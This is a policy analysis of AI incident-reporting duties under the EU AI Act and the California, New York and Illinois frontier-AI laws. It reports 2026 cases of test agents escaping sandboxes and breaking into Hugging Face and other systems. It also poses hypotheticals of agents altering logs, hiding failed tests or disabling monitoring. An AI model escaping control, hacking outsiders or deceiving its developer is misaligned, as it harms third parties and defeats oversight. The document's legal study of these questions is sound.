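Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but Tech Policy Press's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains that the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026. The best-known incidents happened in the three months before that date.

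### Was the Hugging Face break-in a serious incident?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), Commission officials said that OpenAI had told them about the incident before it became public. Anthropic had done the same with three break-ins during its own tests. It is still unclear whether either company was required to tell the Commission.

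Nobody was killed or injured in the attack on Hugging Face. The platform matters to AI developers, but it would be hard to show that an attack on it irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The remaining possible grounds for reporting are fundamental rights and property. A hack that exposes personal data can break data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right in the EU, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data. An intrusion can also take up a lot of staff time and force the victim to rebuild servers. It is unclear whether this counts as "serious harm to property", because the Act does not specify whether property includes data and computer systems or how costly the harm must be.

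Fischer and Presta conclude that the definition arguably does not cover the attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Code and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models both count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

However, the guidelines are not binding, and a voluntary code cannot add a fifth item to the four that legislators listed in Article 3(49). If the Commission fined a company for failing to report a hack and the company appealed, the EU's courts would have to apply that list. The company could argue that the list does not include hacks, though this would be awkward for a signatory such as OpenAI, because the code treats cyberattacks as reportable within five days.

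The simplest solution would be for the legal definition to include unauthorised access to someone else's computer system. People outside the company can often verify such access, as they can an air bag deployment. The company would also not have to decide, within days, whether a stranger's losses were serious.

### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

Even if the break-in was a serious incident, the Act may not apply to a model that is still in testing. The Commission has explained its position to the regulatory news service MLex (2026) and to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a further explanation from a Commission official in October. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer whose analysis appears in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, and Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, are among those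 who doubt that the law is so clear. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, has also objected.

| Question | Text of the Act | Commission's reading | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the research exemption cover an escape? | Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions | The rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico) | Pre-market testing is generally outside the Act, so incidents there may fall through it (Huijts) |
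| Can an unreleased model count as being on the market? | The preamble leaves out purely internal uses, provided that they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights | Internal use, including testing, might count, and the Commission will assess each incident separately (MLex) | Case-by-case assessment does not give companies legal certainty (Lagodinsky) |
| Do the duties begin during development? | Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from development, and the preamble expects a report if development causes a serious incident | The duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement (Soares) | The Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, so applying its powers to unreleased models is a complex question (Gori) |

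The Commission's three statements lead to different results. Suppose a company begins testing an unreleased hacking agent in a poorly isolated environment on Monday, and the agent breaks into a Belgian firm on Thursday. If the duties apply from the start of pre-training, the company may already have broken the law on Monday by failing to manage the risk. If the Act applies only after the escape, the company did nothing unlawful under it before Thursday, but then had to report a break-in that the Act had not required it to prevent. If the agent breaks into a firm in Ohio instead, the company may not have to report it, because any effect on the EU market would be indirect.

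The exception for real-world testing does not resolve this. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. That describes a planned trial, and an agent that escapes by accident is not taking part in one. However, the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market, so it is much less useful to a company whose escaped agent runs on a model it already sells.

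People who worked on the law disagree about whether it covers AI that has not been released. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including its lead negotiator on the Act, Brando Benifei, argue in the same article that the rules do not cover research, testing or development. Andrš (2026) takes a position closer to the Commission's in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that the Act may cover models that companies never release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

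Uuk is right that a sensible law would cover unreleased models, since a company whose servers are hacked suffers the same harm whether or not the model has been released. The references to development in Article 55 and in the preamble also support the Commission. But Article 55 binds providers, and the Act defines a provider partly by what it places on the market. A court would have to accept either that a model nobody could buy was on the market, or that a company's duties for its released models extend to the ones it is still building. A court might accept either argument, but a lawyer with five days to advise on whether to file a report can't be certain that it would.

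Lagodinsky wants the Commission to clarify its interpretation as soon as possible, and says the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to be very broad. The Commission could at least choose one of its three answers and publish it. Companies would then know whether to report an escape when it happens, and anyone who disagreed with the answer could challenge it.

### What OpenAI reported and what it did not

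On 7 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about a German wiki for software developers, which thousands of AI agents had used as their own message board. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that the agents were allowed to read the wiki but not to post on it.

This incident is even harder to fit into the legal definition than the Hugging Face attack. Hennis finds no death, no failure of critical infrastructure, no published evidence of a breach of fundamental-rights obligations and nothing that resembles serious harm to property. The Commission has not said which provision OpenAI filed under. OpenAI may have thought it safer to report too much than too little. It has also acknowledged that it needs to disclose more, which would be hard to reconcile with a narrow reading of the definition.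 Outside researchers published their account of the wiki three days before the Commission confirmed that it had OpenAI's report, but OpenAI may have filed earlier.

If OpenAI filed its report well before it knew that the researchers had found its agents, the reporting duty gave the Commission information that nobody else had. If it filed afterwards, the Commission learned little that it could not have read online. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that Regnier declined to say when the report arrived. The agents were active on the wiki between 11 May and 2 July, and Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew about the episode for weeks before saying anything publicly. The Commission could publish the filing date without revealing trade secrets or security weaknesses.

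According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report a third incident, in May, in which its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. She says the Act required a report. OpenAI could reply that the definition and the testing exemption raise the same doubts here as in its other two incidents. Outsiders cannot tell why it reported those two doubtful cases but not this one.

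### The AI Office's requests

The AI Office first used its new powers on 29 August 2026. Mondaq describes two sets of requests for information. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither set was about a particular incident.

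A request for information is a legally binding demand for documents and answers, which the AI Office uses before deciding whether to open a formal case. The AI Office must state the request's purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. Unlike an incident report, a request does not depend on whether the company considers something serious. If the AI Office asks about every escape since January, the company must answer about all of them. Incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

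Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported on 14 October 2026 that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that month about their incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the Commission considered the information the companies had volunteered insufficient. It was not public whether these were simple requests or formal decisions.

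On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. She said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

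A request for information can help with this last problem by prompting a company to search its logs for incidents that its monitoring missed. But the AI Office still gets its answers from the company, and they will only be as complete as the logs.

The French technology site KultureGeek reports in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

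By early December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company or found that either had broken the Act. Several news reports had already called these requests an investigation, which overstated how far the matter had gone. In formal proceedings, the Commission would examine a suspected breach by a named company. It could fine the company for that breach only if it then found that the breach had occurred.

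If the Commission opens proceedings, they may concern risk assessment rather than late or missing reports. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. It would then not need to decide whether a hack is a serious incident, because the duty to assess risks does not depend on that definition. It would still have to show that the duty applied to a model in testing.

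### Routes that bypass the provider

The Commission can also learn of an incident from someone other than the company responsible. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes two confidential online channels: the Whistleblower Tool, for people who work at technology companies, and the Compliance Tool, for people who use their products. Both are for reporting illegal conduct to the authorities, so a person with doubts about an incident must suspect a breach of the law but isn't expected to prove it.

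An employee may know that managers saw an incident and decided not to report it, which a provider's own report will never reveal. More than 100 people at Cruise could have told a regulator about the dragging. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. These protections will probably help an engineer in San Francisco less, because the engineer's employer, contract and courts are all in the United States. Most of the staff who know about these incidents probably work there, so confidentiality may matter more to them than the legal right not to be dismissed.

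According to Mondaq, companies that build products on somebody else's model have a separate right under Article 89(2) to complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has infringed the Act, and the office can base an inquiry on a well-supported complaint. These companies often see faults in a model early because their own customers complain to them. But they depend on the provider for access to the model, which gives them a reason not to complain.

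The owner of the German wiki was not a customer of this kind, so Article 89(2) would not have helped. Anyone in that position can still contact the AI Office, or complain to a national authority if they think someone has broken the Act. They first have to work out that the intruder was an AI agent and whose agent it was, and the evidence may be on the provider's servers. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

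The AI Office, which has to read these reports, employs around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express, and Benifei considers that nowhere near enough. A victim of a break-in may also have to report it under other EU laws. If the attack exposed personal data, the victim generally has 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority, and some organisations must report cyberattacks under the NIS 2 Directive. Those reports go to different authorities, and they describe what happened to the victim's systems without necessarily identifying an AI model as the cause. The AI Office could compare them with what AI companies have filed to find incidents that the companies missed or left out.

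## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws also cover models that a company uses only internally, so they avoid the EU's uncertainty about unreleased models. However, they define a critical safety incident so narrowly that an AI agent could break into a company and copy its files without the agent's developer having to tell any of the three states.

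SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. Operators have no reporting duty under the law, so a hospital that runs an agent built on a frontier model does not have to report an incident to the state or tell the developer.

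### The four kinds of incident

The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*.

| Kind of incident | Does it require death or injury? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, property damage of more than $1 billion is enough |
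| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, and it does not require any other harm |

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

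- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Property can be intangible, so damage to data may count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

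These thresholds can have odd results. A developer must report losing control of a model if one person breaks a finger as a result, but probably doesn't have to report a cyberattack by the model that costs its victims $900 million and injures nobody. The developer would have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it led to a death or an injury, whereas the EU's code of practice asks for a report within five days.

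### A model that deceives its developer

The fourth kind of incident is the only one that can require a report before anyone has suffered harm. It is also unusual because it makes deception of the company that has to report a reportable event in itself. All of these conditions must apply:

- A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques".
- It uses them against its developer.
- The deception serves to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
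- It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.
- It "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The second condition excludes most false reports by agents. The hospital's calendar agent misled the hospital about the deleted appointments but did not deceive its developer. An agent that uses a stolen password to enter a stranger's server is also excluded, because it deceives the server's owner. If an agent falsified the activity logs its developer uses to monitor it, the second and third conditions would probably be met. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", so the developer could still argue that the false entries were a mistake.

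Under the exception for evaluations, a company doesn't have to file a report every time a model lies to researchers who are testing whether it will. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deception. It probably doesn't apply if a company is testing a model's hacking skills and the model unexpectedly disables the company's monitoring and hides this.

The last condition leaves the most to the developer's judgement. Suppose a coding agent hides a failed test from its developer's monitoring software to finish a task. Engineers might disagree about whether this is a minor bug or evidence that the model would also hide something much more dangerous. SB 53 does not specify how large an increase in risk is "material" or what baseline to compare it with, so a developer that wants to avoid filing a report can reasonably treat the incident as a minor bug.

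The clause also has no effect while a deception is working, because the time limit starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that believes its model's false account hasn't discovered it. Reports will therefore cover only deceptions that fail or that somebody uncovers later. To find the rest, a developer needs records that the model cannot alter, which SB 53 does not specifically require.

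### Reporting an incident in California

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), California's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If a developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours.

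The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose an agent breaks into the controls of a waterworks and could poison the supply at any moment. If nobody is ill yet, there is no injury and no billion-dollar loss, so SB 53 does not require a warning unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the fourth clause describes. A responsible developer would call the authorities anyway, but the rule should cover imminent danger before anyone is hurt.

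Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they don't have to. A developer that left out something as important as the dragging in the Cruise case could argue that it had no duty to add it later. The best response is to cite a separate provision that prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit confidential reports. Victims and outside researchers can use it to report an incident that the developer missed. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

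These reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Cal OES and the state's attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the victims. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The summary may contain little detail, because so few companies train frontier models that even a brief description could identify one.

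Failing to report can cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in this category. By comparison, NHTSA's maximum penalty for a related series of missing crash reports is about $139 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty provision does not cover them.

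SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for giving the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the disclosure, and share disclosures with directors every quarter.

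The whistleblower section has its own, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes the theft of weights that leads only to property damage. More employees therefore count as covered, but the company does not have to report anything more. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers an incident must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations. Neither law helps much if a company conceals a break-in that it had no duty to report, because the concealment may not violate anything.

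### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then an amended version on 27 March 2026 that brought its definitions closer to California's (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July.

The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both use SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word and keep its 24-hour notice for imminent danger. The main differences are the ordinary reporting deadline and who receives the report.

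| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| Ordinary limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough facts for a reasonable belief that it has | Learning enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
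| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First official summary due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

Developers should be ready to report incidents under Illinois's act from 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives that as the date the act takes effect, and the act's section on incident reports has no separate date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among several duties after the words "beginning January 1, 2028", but in the enacted text that date applies to safety frameworks and independent audits.

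The event that starts the reporting period can matter as much as the number of hours allowed. Suppose an agent takes over a warehouse's machinery without permission and a worker breaks an arm. On day 5, the warehouse sends the developer logs showing that the agent gave the command. On day 12, the developer's investigators confirm it.

In Illinois, the logs are probably enough for a reasonable belief, so the report is due on day 8. In California, it is due on day 20 if "discovering" means receiving the logs, or day 27 if it means confirming the cause. New York's wording is less clear than Illinois's because the codified text, New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), joins two starting points, a determination and a reasonable belief, with "or". A company could claim that it had until day 15, three days after its investigators made their determination. The state could reply that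 the reasonable-belief starting point would then be pointless, since a company could always wait for its own conclusion. Illinois avoids this dispute because its law does not use the determination as a starting point.

The reasonable-belief test makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by prolonging an investigation. But the test doesn't prevent delays from slow detection, because the developer still has to learn the facts first.

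The states also differ on whistleblowing. Illinois copies most of California's whistleblower rules and lets covered employees report concerns directly to the emergency management agency. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

### If an agent steals files and nobody is hurt

In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased frontier model. An agent running on the model leaves the test environment through a network connection that staff forgot to close. It then enters a logistics company's server and copies 4,000 non-public files. Nobody is hurt, and the company spends $2 million on the clean-up.

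| Clause | How it applies | Does it require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | The files are business records, not model weights. Even if they were weights, nobody was injured. | No |
| Catastrophic risk | The agent carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is on the list of conduct. But the harm is far below $1 billion and nobody was injured. | No |
| Loss of control | The developer arguably lost control of the model, but this did not cause death or injury. | No |
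| Deception of the developer | The agent used an open connection and did not hide its activity from the developer. | No |

No report is due in any of the three states. A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm on an enormous scale, so it seems unlikely that one materialised here. This holds even if the second clause covers any harm from such a risk, however small, as a lawyer for the logistics company could argue.

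The answer could change if the agent had also altered the developer's logs to hide the connection. The model would then have deceived its developer to evade monitoring, during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. The incident would still have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that can break into companies and hide it from its developer seems to me a fairly strong candidate, but the law is not clear on this.

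This case resembles several real intrusions in 2026, including those at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout has clearly met the states' definitions. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

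Fischer and Presta's claim is well supported for the first three clauses, since none of the known intrusions is known to have injured anyone or caused losses anywhere near $1 billion. It is less certain for the fourth because, although escaping from a test environment does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer, some agents may have hidden what they were doing. Only the developer has all the logs needed to check, and it also makes the first judgement about catastrophic risk. The word "clearly" in the claim is therefore important because it leaves room for a borderline case.

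### Is the trigger too narrow?

Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. One change limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

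The best argument for a narrow trigger is that a broad one could overwhelm the state. Suppose a developer's agents run a million sessions a day and one in 100,000 includes an unauthorised action, such as opening a folder the user had not mentioned. If every such action were reportable, that developer alone would file about 3,650 reports a year. Most would be trivial, and staff at Cal OES might miss the few that mattered.

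Legal certainty is another advantage. It is usually easier to establish whether somebody was injured than whether an event could have become a disaster. A company that knows exactly what it must report also has less reason to consult lawyers before filing. Because the laws share a definition, a developer does not have to classify the same event in three ways. But the certainty is only partial, because the laws do not define "loss of control" and the deception clause depends on a difficult judgement about risk.

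The main argument against the narrow trigger is that it keeps early warnings private. California's legislature said one reason for requiring reports was to inform authorities promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks". A trigger that mostly requires injuries or billion-dollar losses does not serve that purpose well. If an agent breaks into a small company without hurting anyone, other developers could use the information to fix the same weakness before a similar agent breaks into a hospital.

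Some warnings may still reach the state by another route. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A summary might mention an escape, but the developer decides what to assess, and three months is a long time to wait for news of an intrusion. A large developer must also follow its own published safety framework. If it promised there to report all break-ins, the state could penalise it for failing to do so, which gives developers a reason not to make that promise.

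I think the states should add unauthorised access to computers outside the developer's control as a reportable event. This category would exclude most trivial errors, and the computer's owner could often confirm what happened. It would also cover the logistics company's case, whether or not the agent deceived anyone.

In August, OpenAI also said that SB 53's framework should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). More safeguards might prevent some intrusions, but developers could still leave the others unreported unless the reporting trigger also changed.

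Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new AI safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), but his order cannot change the definition that triggers reporting under SB 53. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of frontier models and developers, so the legislature would have to consider changing the trigger on its own initiative. New York may be able to move faster because its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, according to Wiley.

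### What California has disclosed

As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have disclosed any critical safety incident reports or the number it has received, and Cal OES's page gives no count. Because the reports are confidential, a developer could have filed one about a borderline case without the public knowing.

The first annual summary may give a number, but a zero would be weak evidence of how safely frontier models behaved in 2026, because even a developer that detected every intrusion and followed the law perfectly might have had nothing to report.

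### The federal position

There is still no general federal duty to report incidents involving frontier models. Federal hacking law does not fill the gap. Fischer and Presta note that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that an attacker intentionally gained access without authorisation, a requirement that is hard to apply when an AI system acts by itself.

Congress has not passed a law that overrides the states' reporting rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the administration's attempts to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. A White House framework in March 2026 called for a national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments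 on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. None of these actions has cancelled the reporting duties in California, New York or Illinois.

The administration has had more success stopping a new state law. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate in February to oppose the bill. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

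Under all three laws, the state can designate a federal rule with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements, and developers can then comply with that rule instead. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal system that also required independent audits. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might prevent a developer from reporting an incident to the state.

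The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, is the bill most likely to change the legal position. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. In November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep rules more protective than the federal ones. If the federal deadline were seven days, for example, it might replace California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. New York's deadline would still be of little use for most intrusions unless the federal law also had a broader trigger for reporting, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

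## What a report contains, and what medical device reports miss

Once a company decides to report an incident, the form largely determines what the recipient learns and how soon. If the form requires very little, the authority has to request the rest. A company that must give a full explanation at the start has a reason to delay its report until it has one. Wei and Heim found that proposed reporting systems for general-purpose AI have different goals and sometimes conflicting designs. The forms public bodies have produced so far also differ a good deal.

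### Comparing the forms

The OECD published the most general form in March 2025. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible questions from four existing sources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* lists the framework as non-binding, so governments can change or ignore it.

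The EU has a form for each of its two reporting duties. The form for high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is a draft. The form for the most capable general-purpose models dates from 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. This form follows the Code of Practice, and act legal lists the nine items the Code requires.

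California's SB 53 requires a report to include at least the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description of it, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model.

| Information | OECD | EU draft, high-risk systems | EU Code, general-purpose models | California | Available on day one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Required | Yes | Yes, as a chain of events | Yes, briefly | In outline |
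| Date of the incident | Optional | Yes | Yes, or an estimate | Yes | Often only an estimate |
| Date of detection | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AI system or model | Optional | Yes, with software version | Yes | No | Usually |
| Type of harm | Required | Yes | Yes | Only as a reason why the incident qualifies | Visible harm only |
| People affected | Optional | Estimated number of users | Victim or affected group | No | Rarely the full number |
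| Supporting evidence | Required | No | Description of the evidence | No | Some |
| Cause | Required, as a choice of categories | Preliminary, then final | After the first report | No | Rarely |
| Interaction between AI systems | Optional | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Internal use | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The OECD's mandatory questions suit a public database better than an emergency. Anyone can submit a report, including someone who has only read about the incident in a newspaper, so the date and the system's version are optional. But the reporter must select the AI system's role, for example whether it caused the incident directly, contributed to it or failed to act. A company can usually find the version number in minutes, though it may need weeks to establish the cause. Perset and colleagues accept that authorities may want to ask people with privileged access further questions.

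The EU's draft form for high-risk systems includes the most useful set of dates: when the incident happened, when somebody detected it, and when the company realised it had to report it. In the hospital calendar, these are days 0, 9 and 13. None of the other forms includes the detection date.

A company can quickly supply three of California's four items, but it may need a lawyer's help to state why the incident qualifies. The law does not require the company to name the model or count the people affected. The question about internal use is useful because many of the incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing, and other forms have no direct question about this.

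### What to report first

On the first day, a company can generally describe what it has seen, identify the system and list the steps it has taken, but it often doesn't know when the problem started. The hospital's staff could not have dated the deletions until they traced the missing bookings to the overnight job. Finding the cause and the number of people affected takes even longer.

Cybersecurity law deals with this by requiring different information at each stage. Under the EU's NIS 2 Directive, the early warning at 24 hours only has to indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. The notification at 72 hours adds a first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical traces of the attack. The final report, due a month after that notification, covers the probable cause and the measures taken.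 If the incident is still going on at that point, the organisation sends a progress report instead, then submits the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

The authority also has to respond to the early warning, within 24 hours where possible, and give advice if the organisation asks for it. This gives a company with an intruder on its servers a practical reason to file early.

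China's limits are much shorter. Its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, give critical infrastructure operators one hour to report and most other network operators four hours. These limits apply to incidents in the top three of four severity levels. An operator that cannot yet establish the cause can send the basic facts first and add the rest later. It has 30 days after dealing with the incident to submit a full account.

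A one-hour limit leaves almost no time to investigate, so the operator needs a prepared form and somebody on duty to send it. The operator must also judge how severe the incident is within that hour, when it knows least about it. The limit is worthwhile if the recipient can warn others about the same attack that night. It is less worthwhile if the report sits unread, which was one of NHTSA's reasons for dropping its one-day limit for car crashes.

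Neither law is specifically about AI, and NIS 2's first question, whether a malicious act caused the incident, is hard to answer for an escaped agent. If an agent breaks into a company during a test and its developer did not want it to, it is unclear whether anyone has committed a malicious act. The victim will probably answer yes, because it can see only the intrusion.

The EU's AI forms are also completed in stages, but they require more information at the start. Under the Code, the first report covers seven of the nine items, including the chain of events and the evidence of the model's involvement. The company can leave the root cause and any related pattern of near misses until later, but it must record which information is missing. act legal points out that the template for these reports has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. An official reading a report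 may not know whether a blank answer is temporary.

The high-risk draft does have such a field, and one of its options is a final report concluding that the incident was not reportable. This makes early filing less risky for a company with doubts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) similarly says that a provider should submit an initial report if it can't tell after two days whether a disruption to critical infrastructure is irreversible.

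The draft guidance also lists changes to a system that could destroy evidence, including software updates, new settings, altered log files and switching off monitoring tools. The provider must inform the authority before investigating in a way that makes such changes, so its first report should mention any it is planning. With an agent, the need for such a change could arise within minutes, since the obvious response is to change what the agent is allowed to do. Copying the logs and settings first would usually take little time.

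### Medical devices as a test

The EU's draft report form for high-risk AI systems has fields for a batch number, a firmware version and the date the "manufacturer" learned that the incident was reportable. These fields suggest that the Commission adapted a form for physical products, probably medical devices. Its guidance also takes examples of serious harm to health from medical device guidance. The US has used medical device report forms for decades, and hundreds of the devices they cover now contain AI.

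Manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device may have caused a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again, so the rule covers some near misses. They ordinarily have 30 days to report, but only five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

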